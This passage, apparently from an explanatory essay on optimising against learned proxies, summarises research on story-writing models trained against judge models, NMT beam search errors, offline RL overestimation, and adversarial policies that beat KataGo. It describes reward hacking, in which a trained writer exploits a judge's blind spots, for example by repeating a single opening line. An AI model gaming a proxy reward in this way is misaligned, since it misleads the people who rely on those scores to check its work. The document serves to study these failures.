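The experiment doesn't show that written reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model itself answered without written reasoning, so it may have shared preferences with the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases. They call this check inconclusive.

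In the same study, Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the writer close to its starting point, and the weakest of the five penalties gave the highest gold rating. In the data for which they had KL figures, the rating peaked at 1,122 points with the weakest penalty and 357 with the strongest. Results also kept improving as the judge got larger, even when it was larger than the writer.

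This is evidence against treating every increase in optimisation as dangerous, but the "true" function here is another learned model, the gold model. In one setting, 94% of the best stories produced by training with an answer-only judge began with the same line. Human readers might object to that repetition even if the gold model doesn't penalise it. A rise in gold score shows that the search has not yet found a serious disagreement between the proxy and the gold model, but it can't reveal errors that both models share.

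### Searches whose results people can check

Some of the clearest failures come from games, simulated control and translation, where researchers can check the outcome of a search without relying on another reward model.

#### Machine translation

A neural translation system gives every possible translation a probability, which serves as a learned proxy for quality. It usually looks for a high-scoring translation by beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the k highest-scoring partial sentences at each step. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight language pairs and found that translation quality rose as k increased, then fell. The best k for a language pair ranged from 4 to around 30.

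In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the highest-scoring of all possible translations. For English-to-German, it was empty for more than half of the input sentences.

Multiplying word probabilities can make an empty translation score higher than a good one. If a system gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 80%, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The empty translation scores higher if the system gives a 2% probability to ending the sentence immediately. A narrow beam search will often discard the empty translation at the first step, because several opening words are more likely than stopping.

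Random sampling would produce the empty sentence 2% of the time in this example, so reaching it does not require a vast search. The error in its probability is also small. The main fault is in the objective, because the most probable output need not be a good translation when the probability of good ones is spread over many sentences. Limited search worked well in this case because it did not find the most probable output.

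#### Learning from recorded data

Many offline reinforcement learning methods estimate each action's value as the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. That maximum includes actions that nobody took in the recordings.

Suppose the recorded action in the next state is worth 5, and the network mistakenly gives an unrecorded action a value of 7. The method uses the 7, so with γ = 0.99 the estimate for the previous state is about 2 too high. Further updates pass the error back to earlier states. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a worse result than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent never gets this feedback.

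Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated this effect in a simulated hopping robot. Two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data as it came in, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse because it had to extrapolate to actions with little data. Its update took the maximum of the estimated values, which selected overestimates without any wide search. Both agents received the true rewards, so noisy labels or a wrong objective can't explain the difference. To fix the problem, the paper restricted the agent to actions similar to those in the data.

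#### Superhuman Go programs

Go has an exact definition of winning, and programs can generate as many practice games as computing power allows. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, searches a tree of possible moves and uses a network to estimate the chance of winning from a position. More search makes it stronger against ordinary opponents, so optimising against its imperfect value function usually helps.

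Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. Its main strategy leads KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo's network wrongly evaluates the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Giving KataGo more search made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

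The failure occurred in positions with little data, because they rarely arise when KataGo plays against itself. Another agent had to search for KataGo's mistakes to find them. KataGo was accurate enough on average to beat the best human players, but that did not protect it against this opponent.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-picked examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some protected the program against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.
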